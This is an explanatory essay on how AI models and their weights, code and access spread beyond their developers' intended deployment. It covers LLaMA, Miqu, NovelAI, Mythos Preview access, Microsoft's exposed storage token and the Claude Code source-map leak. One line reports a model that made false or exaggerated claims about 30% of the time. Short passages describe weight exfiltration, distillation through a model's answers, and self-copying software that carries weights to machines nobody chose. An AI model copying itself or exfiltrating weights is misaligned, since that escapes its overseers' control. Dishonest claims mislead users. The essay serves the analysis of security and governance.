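# How AI systems spread beyond the deployment their developers intended

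## What can spread, and when spread is unintended

The spread of an AI system is unintended when the model, its code or access to it reaches people, machines or uses that its developer did not approve. This can happen when a researcher forwards a file, an engineer publishes the wrong folder, an intruder copies a disk, or a competitor trains its own model on the original model's answers. In the best-known early case, LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared with approved researchers, leaked to the public in 2023. Classifying such events requires knowing what left the developer and which of the developer's limits this broke.

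### What a model consists of

The models discussed here are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts those strengths whenever the model makes mistakes on its examples. The resulting numbers, called weights, hold what the model has learned. They are stored in one or more files, which anyone with permission can copy like any other file. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. It requires inference code, a program that loads the weights and carries out the arithmetic in the order set by the model's design.

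Making a model's weights costs far more than copying them. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of graphics chips, describes the weights as the compact, executable form of that investment. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes Nevo and colleagues as saying that in some cases, though not all, a person who acquires the weights could use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The qualification matters because the largest models still need expensive machines to run.

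A model on its own only turns input into output. To act as an agent, it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. (Bengio and colleagues call this software "scaffolding".) The harness writes the prompt, sends it to the model, reads the reply, calls any tool specified in the reply and feeds the result back. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it repeats this loop without a person guiding each step. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness as all code, configuration and execution logic outside the model. In Anthropic's documentation, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

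A harness can be worth taking even without the model it runs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports a comparison on SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in the open-source harness OpenCode and 12% in the commercial harness Cursor. With 50 tasks, those scores amount to one success and six, so the sixfold ratio is unreliable. Still, both runs used the same weights, so any advantage came from the software around them.

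Access credentials and a model's answers can also leave a developer, even when no model file does. A credential, such as a password or the key that identifies a customer's program, gives access to a hosted model, which stays on the developer's or a partner's servers while people use it over a network. Every user receives the model's answers, and a rival can collect them as training material.

| What leaves the developer | What the recipient gains | What the developer can still withdraw |
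|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained model, to run, alter and copy, given inference code and enough hardware | Nothing in the file; only updates, support and hosted services |
| Inference code | The means to run matching weights, and a view of the model's design | Nothing in the copy; the weights, if they stayed behind |
| Harness | Instructions, tools and control logic, which may also work with another model | Access to the hosted model that the harness calls |
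| Access credentials | Use of the hosted model for as long as the credential works | All further use |
| Answers | Text to use directly or to train another model on | Further answers, but none of those already collected |

Developers also build smaller components that do not fit into any row. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the model's architecture and its auxiliary classifiers among the things to protect. The classifiers are separate models that can, for example, screen requests and replies. But the paper expects attackers to target the fully trained weights first. Someone who obtains only those weights does not get the screening that ran alongside them on the developer's servers.

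### Losing a file and losing access

A thief can use a model with either a stolen password or a stolen weights file, and at first the two may be about equally useful. Once the developer notices the theft, it can cancel the password, leaving the thief with at most some saved answers, but the weights file will keep working.

According to Zhang (2026), *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a developer that keeps a model's weights to itself can update the safety filters, watch how people use the model, revoke access through the API (the interface by which other programs send requests) or shut the whole system down. None of these measures affects copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the EU AI Act's definitions, defines the "recall" of an AI system as any measure that aims to return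 it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. The operator of a hosted model can disable it without anyone else's help, whereas the developer of a downloaded model needs the cooperation of everyone who holds a copy.

A lost credential can lead to the loss of the weights. The developer can revoke a login for the system that stores the weights, but this doesn't remove any copy an intruder has already made. The harm therefore depends on what the credential opens. An engineer's key to the model store exposes the weights themselves, while a customer's key to a chatbot does not.

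Developers choose in advance how much of this control to give up. Bengio and colleagues arrange the choices in seven steps, from closed to open. At the first step, no outsider can use the model. At the second, outsiders can use it through a particular application, and at the third, through an API. At the fourth, the API also lets customers train the model further for their own needs. At the fifth, the developer makes the model open-weight by letting anyone download the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek with R1. The sixth step adds the training data and code, with restrictions on use, and the seventh removes those restrictions. Zhang considers the move from the fourth step to the fifth the decisive one.

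The seven steps leave out restricted sharing, in which the developer gives weights or access only to approved people or organisations. This arrangement has caused a good deal of trouble. When it covers weights, it does not fit neatly on either side of Zhang's break, because the developer has chosen the recipients as carefully as it might choose customers of a hosted service, but each recipient now has a copy of the weights.

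### The limits of an intended deployment

A developer defines an intended deployment by limiting who may use the system, on which machines, and for what purposes. Spread is unintended when it breaks any of these limits.

The first limit, on users, may admit a dozen named researchers, all paying customers or the whole world. The second limit is on machines. According to *CloakLM*, inference runs across rented chips, shared data centres and widely separated sites, where the same unchanged weights serve millions of requests. This limit is easier to overlook because people tend to picture a closed model as locked inside its maker's building. A developer may have approved all of those machines, but if an employee of a hosting partner then moves the weights to a private laptop, the laptop is not approved, even though the user is and the work may be. The third limit covers purposes, such as research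 only or no military use. The AI Act's notion of "intended purpose" captures only this third limit. artificialintelligenceact.eu defines the term as the use for which the provider intends an AI system.

Spread counts as unintended only if it goes beyond a limit that the developer expressed beforehand, in a contract, a licence, published terms or a technical barrier. Otherwise, any company could declare an embarrassing use unintended afterwards. The test does not depend on harm, since a model that a developer deliberately published can do damage, and a leaked file can sit unused for years.

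### Kinds of spread

Most of the models that strangers run on their own computers probably reached them through deliberate open release by a developer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) counted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025 on Hugging Face, the main public repository for model files. Writers often call such models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has released. In the established sense of that term, the training data and code would also be public so that others could check and rebuild the work, but many "open" releases contain little besides the weights.

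In a leak, weights, code or access reach people outside the approved group through a mistake or the act of an insider or recipient. In a theft, an intruder takes them. Not everyone draws this line. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), for instance, groups insiders and outsiders together as threats that might exfiltrate weights, meaning carry them out of the developer's systems. That makes sense for a security team that must stop the file from leaving. When tracing how a copy got out, though, it helps to know whether someone misused permission or never had it, because stronger barriers against intruders do little to stop a person with authorized access. The distinction also explains how Bengio and colleagues could find no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, even though LLaMA's weights had leaked more than two years earlier, with no known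 break-in.

In redistribution against a licence, someone who obtained a model file properly passes it on, sells it or builds it into a product in a way the licence forbids. The original may already be free for anyone to download, so the breach does not necessarily give more people access to the model. But it can separate the file from the licence's conditions, so that the next user never sees them.

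Someone can imitate a model through its answers without copying any files. The usual technique is distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs and so acquires similar abilities. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* distinguishes attacks of this kind, which work through a model's query interface, from attacks on the stored weights. Some of them use more than the visible text, such as the numerical scores from which a language model picks each next word. The person asking the questions may be a paying customer with an approved account, but if the terms of service forbid training on the answers, doing so violates the limit on what the model may be used for.

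The last kind of unintended spread is self-copying. A weight-based replicator is software that carries or fetches a model's weights, runs them on a new machine and repeats the process from there. A person may start only the first copy, whereas in the other unintended kinds a person makes a decision or a mistake at each step. Later copies can end up on machines that nobody chose.

Lawmakers have their own lists, which differ. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the explanatory text of the AI Act, lists accidental leakage, unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft separately. The security commitment in the EU's code of practice for developers, as artificialintelligenceact.eu gives it, mentions unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft, but does not list accidents separately. New York's legislature at first went further. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible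 AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary of the bill, quotes a definition of "safety incident" that included theft, inadvertent release and the "escape" of a model's weights, which could cover self-copying. The final act is much narrower. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that its item on weights covers unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration only where death or bodily injury results. None of the four texts explicitly mentions imitating a model through its answers.

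### Three test cases

Suppose a developer gives a model's weights to an approved researcher, who passes the file to a friend. This is a leak by a recipient. It breaks the developer's limits on who may use the model and where it may run, even if the friend does the kind of research the developer had in mind. If the researcher had instead lent the friend a password to a hosted model, that would still be a leak, but the developer could end it by cancelling the account.

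In the second case, a company publishes weights for everyone and then dislikes what somebody does with them. The company meant the weights to reach any person and any machine, so in that respect the spread is intended. Whether anything unintended has happened depends on the licence. If it sets no conditions on use, the company may regret the release, but nothing unintended has happened. If it forbids the use in question, the user has broken the third limit but not the other two. In a similar case, Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway. They conclude that such terms are often hard to enforce and that the availability of the weights is the more pressing matter for governance. They may well be right about enforcement, but the licence still matters for the classification,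 because without the clause there would have been no limit to break.

The third case is a vendor that installs a model on its customers' machines without asking them. In the spring of 2026, the computer scientist Alexander Hanff reported in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* that Google's Chrome browser had written a file called weights.bin to disk without requesting consent, and downloaded it again if the user deleted it. The file held the weights of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model that runs on the user's device. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports that its writer found the file on a Mac, in the normally hidden folder where Hanff had said it would be.

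Gemini Nano spread only as far as Google intended. Google announced in 2024 that it would build the model into desktop Chrome, according to SlashGear's *Chrome's 4GB AI Model Is Installed On Millions Of PCs*, and the model reached the users, machines and functions the company had planned for. The computers' owners, however, had not chosen it. SlashGear's writer thought the model itself harmless enough but objected that Google had not asked users. Kerns (2026), in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*, reports that users can switch the feature off in the browser's settings and that the download needs about 20 gigabytes of free space, although the model takes up only about four.

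An owner's consent is thus separate from a developer's intention, and a deployment can have one without the other. The vendor is also exposed, because its weights are now on computers it does not control. A customer who copied weights.bin out of the browser's folder to run it in another program would take it beyond the machines and purposes Google supplied it for.

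## Restricted sharing and how it fails

A developer that shares a model with approved outsiders depends on every one of them to keep it from everyone else. If forty laboratories hold the weights, one careless employee at any of them can make the model public, and the other laboratories cannot undo the leak. Meta in 2023 and Mistral, a French AI company, in 2024 each gave weights to chosen outsiders and soon found them circulating in public. In April 2026, a few unauthorised people gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that the American company Anthropic had reserved for selected organisations.

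### How the risk grows with each recipient

Suppose that each recipient has the same probability p of letting the secret out over some period, and that one recipient's conduct has no bearing on another's. A single recipient then keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, and all n of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The values of p here are invented, because developers do not publish leak rates. At p = 0.5%, each recipient has only a one in 200 chance of leaking, but the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 40 recipients, passes 50% at 139, and reaches about 92% with 500.

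| Chance that one recipient leaks | 10 recipients | 40 recipients | 200 recipients | 500 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% | 63% | 92% |
| 2% | 18% | 55% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The figure of 18% appears three times in the table because the result depends almost entirely on the expected number of leaks, n multiplied by p, which is 0.2 in all three cases. A developer that goes from 40 recipients to 200 must therefore make each one one-fifth as likely to leak to keep the overall risk the same.

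In practice, however, some recipients are more likely to leak than others. Suppose that thirty-nine of the forty each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and the last has a 16% chance. The average is still about 0.5%, and the chance of at least one leak is about 19%, close to the earlier figure. Removing the riskiest recipient cuts that chance to about 4%, while removing any other leaves it at about 19%. A developer that can identify its riskiest recipient can therefore reduce the risk far more by removing that one than by trimming the list at random.

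The recipients' risks are also not independent. If all forty stored the weights with the same cloud company, and the file could escape only through a fault there, the developer would face one risk instead of forty and the formula would overstate the danger. Publicity can make the formula understate it, by making every recipient a more attractive target at once. The value of p also depends on the period it covers. If 0.5% is the chance per year and forty recipients hold the file for three years, the chance of at least one leak is about 45%.

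It is also unclear who should count as a recipient, because developers approve organisations but any individual inside them could leak the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, who thought that thousands of people at the roughly forty companies with Mythos Preview probably had access, and that a leak was "bound to happen". Lindner was estimating, and he spoke after the event, but the arithmetic supports his general point. If 2,000 people each independently had a 0.05% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%.

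### LLaMA, February to July 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026), Meta shared the code and training details, but researchers and officials had to apply for the weights. Meta said it would decide on applicants case by case (CyberScoop, *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*). The four LLaMA models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). In Meta's tests, they matched or beat some much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.

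Meta wanted outside help with known faults of language models, such as bias, toxic comments and made-up facts. Successful applicants downloaded the weights to their own machines. This suited the research because they could alter the models as they wished, but it also ended Meta's technical control over those copies. From then on, Meta relied on the recipients to keep to the terms.

On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, to download LLaMA as a torrent. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the file to others, so no central server has to hold it. Someone also filed a request on Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to add the torrent link. CyberScoop described LLaMA as the most powerful language model then available to the public. Within weeks, programmers had versions running on laptops and phones.

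In Meta's first response, a spokesperson conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Björkegren writes that the company also "initially fought to take down" the weights, and GitHub's public archive of copyright complaints includes one that Meta filed in March 2023 against a repository with a script for downloading them. Such complaints can get a link or a hosted copy removed, but they don't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

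The person who leaked LLaMA has not been publicly identified. Somebody posted a link to Meta's weights, which Meta had offered only to applicants. The obvious suspect is an approved researcher or a colleague with access to the same machine, but an impostor could also have obtained approval under a false name, or an intruder could have copied the files from a recipient's computer, which would be theft. Meta's remark about circumventing the approval process fits an impostor at least as well as a disloyal researcher.

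In a letter of 6 June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal hinted that Meta may have wanted LLaMA to spread (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They put "leak" in quotation marks and noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. That gives Meta a possible motive for tolerating the spread, but it is not evidence that the company arranged it, and Meta's attempts to remove copies count against the idea.

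The senators mainly complained that Meta should have foreseen the leak. They called it regrettable "but predictable", described the company's safeguards as seemingly minimal, and found no sign in the LLaMA paper that Meta had considered the consequences of the model becoming public. They also complained that LLaMA would write a message for a fraudster posing as someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

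The senators inferred much of this from what Meta had published, and did not claim to know how the approval process had worked. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, by what criteria, and what technical and administrative barriers it had set against further distribution. These are roughly the facts needed to put real values of n and p into the formula. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering researchers an API, or letting them run the model in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) that Meta controlled. Either arrangement would have kept the weights at Meta.

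On 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 and let the public download its weights. Björkegren reports that developers built many variants on the Llama models, and that Meta had counted nearly 350 million downloads by 2024. The leak may have weakened the case for guarding Llama 2, but Meta also had its own commercial reasons for releasing it. In March, soon after the leak, CyberScoop quoted a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which said Meta was trying to exploit an "open access" niche to set itself apart. The order of events alone does not show whether the leak or these commercial reasons led to the release.

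Between the leak and the release of Llama 2, people who respected Meta's terms were worse off than people who ignored them. A company that obeyed the licence could not build on the model, and a cautious university might not let its staff download it, while a fraudster would simply ignore the licence. Chris Meserole, who directed an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all". He said the public still had little access to it, while every malicious actor who wanted the model could get it. "Every" was an exaggeration, since running the larger versions took skill and equipment, but he had identified a disadvantage of failed restriction that an open release does not have.

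### Miqu and NovelAI

In January 2024 Mistral lost control of a model that it had shared with a smaller group than Meta had. On 28 January an account named Miqu Dev uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's hosted models and speculated about its origin. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that the model was Mistral's and blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said the file was a quantised version of an old model, stored with fewer bits per weight to save memory.

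The Miqu case is clearer than LLaMA's because Mistral publicly attributed the leak to an employee of a customer. That account comes only from the company, and Mensch named neither the employee nor the customer. He did say that the file was watermarked. Watermarks can help a developer trace a leak if each recipient's copy carries a different one, but Mensch did not say whether Mistral had identified the customer this way.

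By Mensch's account, Mistral had made the model to start work quickly with a few selected customers. An overenthusiastic employee at one of them leaked it, even though businesses with a contract to lose might be expected to be more careful than a large, loosely vetted group of researchers. Mistral didn't try very hard to recover the file. Mensch left a comment on its Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader might consider crediting the company. He could be relaxed about the leak because the model was out of date and Mistral had derived it from Llama 2, which Meta had already published.

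NovelAI's models leaked in October 2022 through a break-in rather than through an approved recipient. The company sold a subscription service for writing stories and generating images, and its customers used the models over a network. It announced that on 6 October an intruder had broken into its GitHub account and other repositories, and that proprietary software and source code had leaked. The files soon circulated as a torrent, and people who downloaded them could run NovelAI's image models on their own computers.

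The NovelAI case seems to conflict with the finding by Bengio and colleagues that, up to December 2025, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented. In its announcement, NovelAI mentioned software and source code but not weights, which may be why the case did not count as confirmed. Bengio and colleagues may also have meant only large general-purpose models, which NovelAI's image generator was not.

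NovelAI's experience shows that the formula leaves out the developer itself. If q is the chance that the model escapes from the developer's own systems, then the chance of at least one escape, still assuming independence, is

1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n

With no outside recipients, this comes to q, which is not zero. With q at an invented 2% and forty recipients at 0.5% each, it comes to about 20%, or two points more than for the recipients alone. With that many recipients, they matter much more than the developer's own weaknesses. For a developer with poor security and three careful partners, the developer's own weaknesses would matter more.

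### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Mythos Preview and gave selected organisations access to the model over a network, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could test and secure their own systems. The company considered the model dangerous to release widely because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the participants included Apple, Amazon, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, Nvidia and about forty others.

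Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, that a handful of unauthorized users in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The source provided screenshots and a live demonstration, and Bloomberg also saw documentation. The forum was a private channel on the chat service Discord whose members hunted for information about unreleased models, according to the longer extract of Bloomberg's text in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*.

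The reported route ran through a supplier. One member of the forum worked for an outside contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models and had credentials for that work. The group combined this access with details exposed in an earlier data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI systems, and used them to guess where Anthropic had put the new model. It seems to have needed no novel attack. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that all it took was "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". (His company sells defences against intruders, so he had an interest in the lesson.)

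If this account is right, none of the invited companies was at fault. The contractor was not one of the firms that Anthropic had chosen to receive Mythos Preview for their own use, so counting only those firms would have left it out of n. The case is also hard to classify as either a leak or a theft. The forum member had permission to use some of Anthropic's systems, which makes the case look like a leak by an insider, but the others had no permission, and the published accounts do not establish whether the contractor's work covered Mythos Preview.

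Anthropic confirmed less than Bloomberg's source claimed. A spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no indication the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. The claim that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models comes only from the source.

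The group does not appear to have done any damage. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group gave the model harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. Its members reportedly avoided cyberattacks at least partly to escape detection. A developer that watches for dangerous requests may not notice intruders who avoid making them.

Publicity may have made an intrusion more likely. Tim Mackey of Black Duck Software, another security company, told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had been "effectively a challenge", like a capture-the-flag contest for hackers. Mackey was speculating about motive, but his explanation fits a forum devoted to finding unreleased models. Restricted sharing may have this problem in general, because a developer that explains why a model is too dangerous for the public also tells curious people what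 to look for.

On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez relayed Bloomberg's report that the group still had access. In June, O'Brien (2026) wrote in *China may have accessed Mythos* that the group reportedly had access to the model for two weeks before Anthropic discovered the breach and cut off that access. Anthropic does not seem to have published the results of its investigation, so the details of how long the intrusion lasted and how the company stopped it come only from second-hand reports.

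In June, Albergotti (2026) reported a more serious allegation in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. One unnamed person said that the American government suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Albergotti could not say which group it was, how it had got in, or how the White House had learned of it. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the export controls. Lindner had said in April that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. His reasoning makes Chinese access plausible, but one anonymous source's report of a suspicion does not confirm it.

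Meanwhile the list of recipients had grown. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* put the number of firms with continuing access at 200 in June. With the invented leak rate of 0.5%, going from forty recipients to 200 would raise the chance of at least one leak from 18% to 63%. Success creates pressure to expand a defensive programme, because each organisation left out has a fair argument for joining and each admission alone adds only a small risk.

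### Ending access and recovering a copy

Anthropic could end the forum's intrusion because the group had access to the model but no copy of its weights.

In June 2026 Anthropic showed how completely a developer can withdraw access to a hosted model. On 12 June the American government ordered it to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including its own employees, to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards for public use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received the directive at 5:21 that afternoon and had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* reports that it did so, although the company said it had deployed a commercial model to hundreds of millions of people. Meta could not withdraw its model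 in this way in March 2023, even though the weights had been public for only days.

Anthropic could also withdraw access selectively. According to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview after the order, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off. A developer that has handed out weights can only ask selected recipients to stop using them.

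Hosting is the much safer way to share a model because the developer can end an intrusion once it knows of one, but hosting does not help the developer find out sooner. Two weeks is a long time for strangers to have access to a model that can find serious software flaws. Cutting them off would not have erased their knowledge of any flaws they had found. They could also have saved a large number of the model's answers to train another model, a possibility Albergotti raised about the alleged Chinese access.

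### The case for sharing anyway

A developer could rule out leaks from recipients by not sharing its model at all. But then outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves, and would have to take the developer's word for what it can do and how safely it behaves.

Hawley and Blumenthal criticized Meta but accepted much of the argument for sharing. They wrote that many experts "compellingly argue" that open access helps to develop safeguards, because a larger community can find and fix weaknesses. They accepted that access to a full model allows research and testing that closed systems such as GPT-4 do not readily permit, and they worried that keeping AI expertise inside a few large companies could stifle competition. They questioned whether Meta had taken enough care, but did not claim that it should have kept LLaMA to itself.

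How much outsiders can examine depends on what they receive. Through an API, a researcher can send thousands of questions and study the answers, which is enough to find many kinds of harmful behaviour. Someone with the weights can also examine the calculations inside the model, or retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. The sandbox that the senators mentioned would offer an intermediate level of access, letting researchers work closely with the model while it stayed on the developer's machines. The developer would have to provide computing power and staff time, and researchers would have to trust that the developer was not watching their work or limiting what they could find.

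Outsiders have also made practical use of restricted access. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mozilla said in April 2026 it had found and patched 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser with a preview of Mythos. The count is Mozilla's own, and it does not show how many of the flaws were serious or how many Mozilla would have found without the model. Still, attackers can no longer use those flaws against up-to-date browsers, and Anthropic did not have to offer the same tool to everyone for Mozilla to fix them.

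The benefit of adding a recipient depends on which of these two purposes the sharing serves. Examining a model favours a short list, because a few capable and independent teams may find most of what there is to find, while the fiftieth adds little knowledge and as much risk as the first. When organisations use a model to repair their own software, the fiftieth has its own flaws to fix and may gain as much as the first. The developer then has a reason to lengthen the list, and can use the formula to estimate the added risk. The Mythos case complicates this comparison. According to the published account, the strangers got in through a contractor whose job was to evaluate Anthropic's models, which is the kind of outside scrutiny that justifies restricted sharing.

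Some developers have initially restricted what they release instead of who receives it. Björkegren recounts that OpenAI published a smaller, less capable version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, before the full one. Anyone could study the early version, so its safety did not depend on recipients keeping it secret. This approach allows time to look for problems before the strongest version comes out. It does not help a developer that never intends to publish that version, or researchers who need to examine it now.

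Hosting also gives the developer, and any government with power over the developer, control over the outsiders who are supposed to check the developer's work. ENISA lost its access in June because of a dispute between an American company and the US government. An outside body with its own copy of the weights could have continued working, but the weights could also have leaked from there.

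## Accidental publication of code and files

A developer can also publish its own private material by accident. Usually an employee is doing a routine task, such as releasing an update or sharing a dataset, with a tool whose settings publish more than the employee intended. The intended part works normally, so no one has an obvious reason to check what else was published. An outsider may find the extra material first, and by then the developer may not know who else has a copy.

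Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed files through a storage link that stayed open from 2020 to 2023. In March 2026, Anthropic made two similar mistakes in less than a week, first with the system behind its website and then with a software package that exposed the source code of Claude Code.

### A storage link open for three years

Microsoft researchers wanted to give away some image-recognition models. They put the files in a storage account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and posted a download link in a public GitHub repository. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed code that gives access to anyone with the link. Whoever creates the token chooses which files it covers, what visitors may do with them and when it expires.

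Wiz, the security company that found the exposure, reported in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the researchers got all three choices wrong. Their token opened the whole storage account, which also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft (2023) said that both employees had since left. The token also let visitors change and delete files, though they only needed to read them. An attacker could have put malicious code into the models, and people who trusted Microsoft's repository would then have run it.

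The token was due to expire in October 2021, but the day after its expiry date someone extended it to 2051. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled the token two days later, almost three years after the link first appeared on GitHub.

An administrator checking the storage account would have seen it listed as private. Azure didn't log the creation of such tokens, so nobody could look up which ones existed. Microsoft's scanner for exposed secrets in public code had detected this link, but Rewterz, another security company, reports that a bug made the system mark the alert as a false positive.

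Fortune (2023) quotes Microsoft as saying that the link exposed no customer data. It is harder to establish whether anyone besides Wiz used the link, because Azure logs such access in detail only if the account's owner has turned logging on. Wiz recommends keeping files meant for outsiders in a separate storage account. If the researchers had done this, the same mistake would have exposed only the files they wanted to share.

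### Anthropic's unpublished drafts

Anthropic's website ran on a content management system, a program for preparing and storing pages, images and documents before publication. The system made every uploaded file public by default. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune's *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that anyone with some technical knowledge could list the system's files and retrieve them without logging in. A draft could therefore be public even if no page on the website linked to it.

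Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, examined the files for Fortune and found nearly 3,000 that Anthropic had not published. Many were discarded images and logos. There were also details of a private retreat for European chief executives and a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic would share with selected organisations in April. The draft described Mythos as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities and set out a cautious release, starting with a small group of early users, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*.

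Anthropic closed the store on 26 March, after Fortune called. It blamed human error in configuring the system and said that the drafts did not involve its AI systems, customer data or security architecture. So nobody could have used the files to run Mythos, but outsiders learned of the model before Anthropic was ready to announce it.

### How the source code of Claude Code got out

Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming, runs on the user's own computer and calls a Claude model over the network. Many users install it from npm, a public registry of software packages. Anthropic had always distributed the program this way, but in a form that is very hard for people to read. Before a release, a tool called a bundler combines the programmers' files and compresses them. It might shorten a variable named `unpaidInvoices` to `a`, which doesn't change how the program runs.

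The compression also makes faults hard to trace, because error messages refer to positions in the compressed file. Bundlers can therefore produce a source map, a file that matches each position to the original line and can include the full original text. The map helps the company's programmers fix bugs, but anyone else who obtains it can use it to undo the compression.

*Weaponizing Trust Signals*, an analysis by the security company Trend Micro, traces the Claude Code leak to two settings. Bun, the bundler that Anthropic used, makes source maps by default. Anthropic's .npmignore file, which lists what to leave out of an npm package, lacked the one line needed to exclude them. As a result, the package for version 2.1.88, which Anthropic released on 31 March 2026, included a 59.8-megabyte source map.

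Security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file and announced it on X, where his post drew more than 28 million views, according to The Hacker News, a security news site. The source code contained roughly 1,900 files and 512,000 lines.

Accounts differ on where readers found that code. According to Trend Micro's analysis, the source map contained the full text, while Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. At 59.8 megabytes, the map was large enough to hold all 512,000 lines at about 117 characters each. Both accounts could be true, in which case Anthropic made a second mistake by leaving the archive publicly accessible.

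Anthropic removed the package and released a clean version. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the release process included some manual steps and "we didn't do one of the steps correctly". In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, Nolan (2026) reports that Roy Paz of the security company LayerX thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards, but Anthropic denied this. She also reports that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in much the same way in February 2025. This time, Cherny's remedy was to automate more of the process and have Claude check the results (Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language*). He said nobody had lost their job.

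The leak did not include the weights of any Claude model, and Anthropic said that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Readers of the code found unfinished features, including Kairos, a version of the agent that would keep working in the background without being asked. According to a note in the code described in *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the eighth version of a model code-named Capybara made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. Capybara appears to be another name for Mythos. Cherny cautioned that most of Anthropic's experiments never reach customers and said the company was undecided about Kairos, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026).

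### Mirrors, rewrites and malware

Within hours, people had posted complete copies, or mirrors, on GitHub, and other users then forked them. A fork is a copy of a repository in another user's account, which GitHub keeps linked to the original. Making one takes a click, so a large number of forks shows wide interest but does not show that many people studied or ran the code. The personal blog post *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* (wshoffner.dev) reports that copies also went to decentralised platforms that do not respond to takedown notices.

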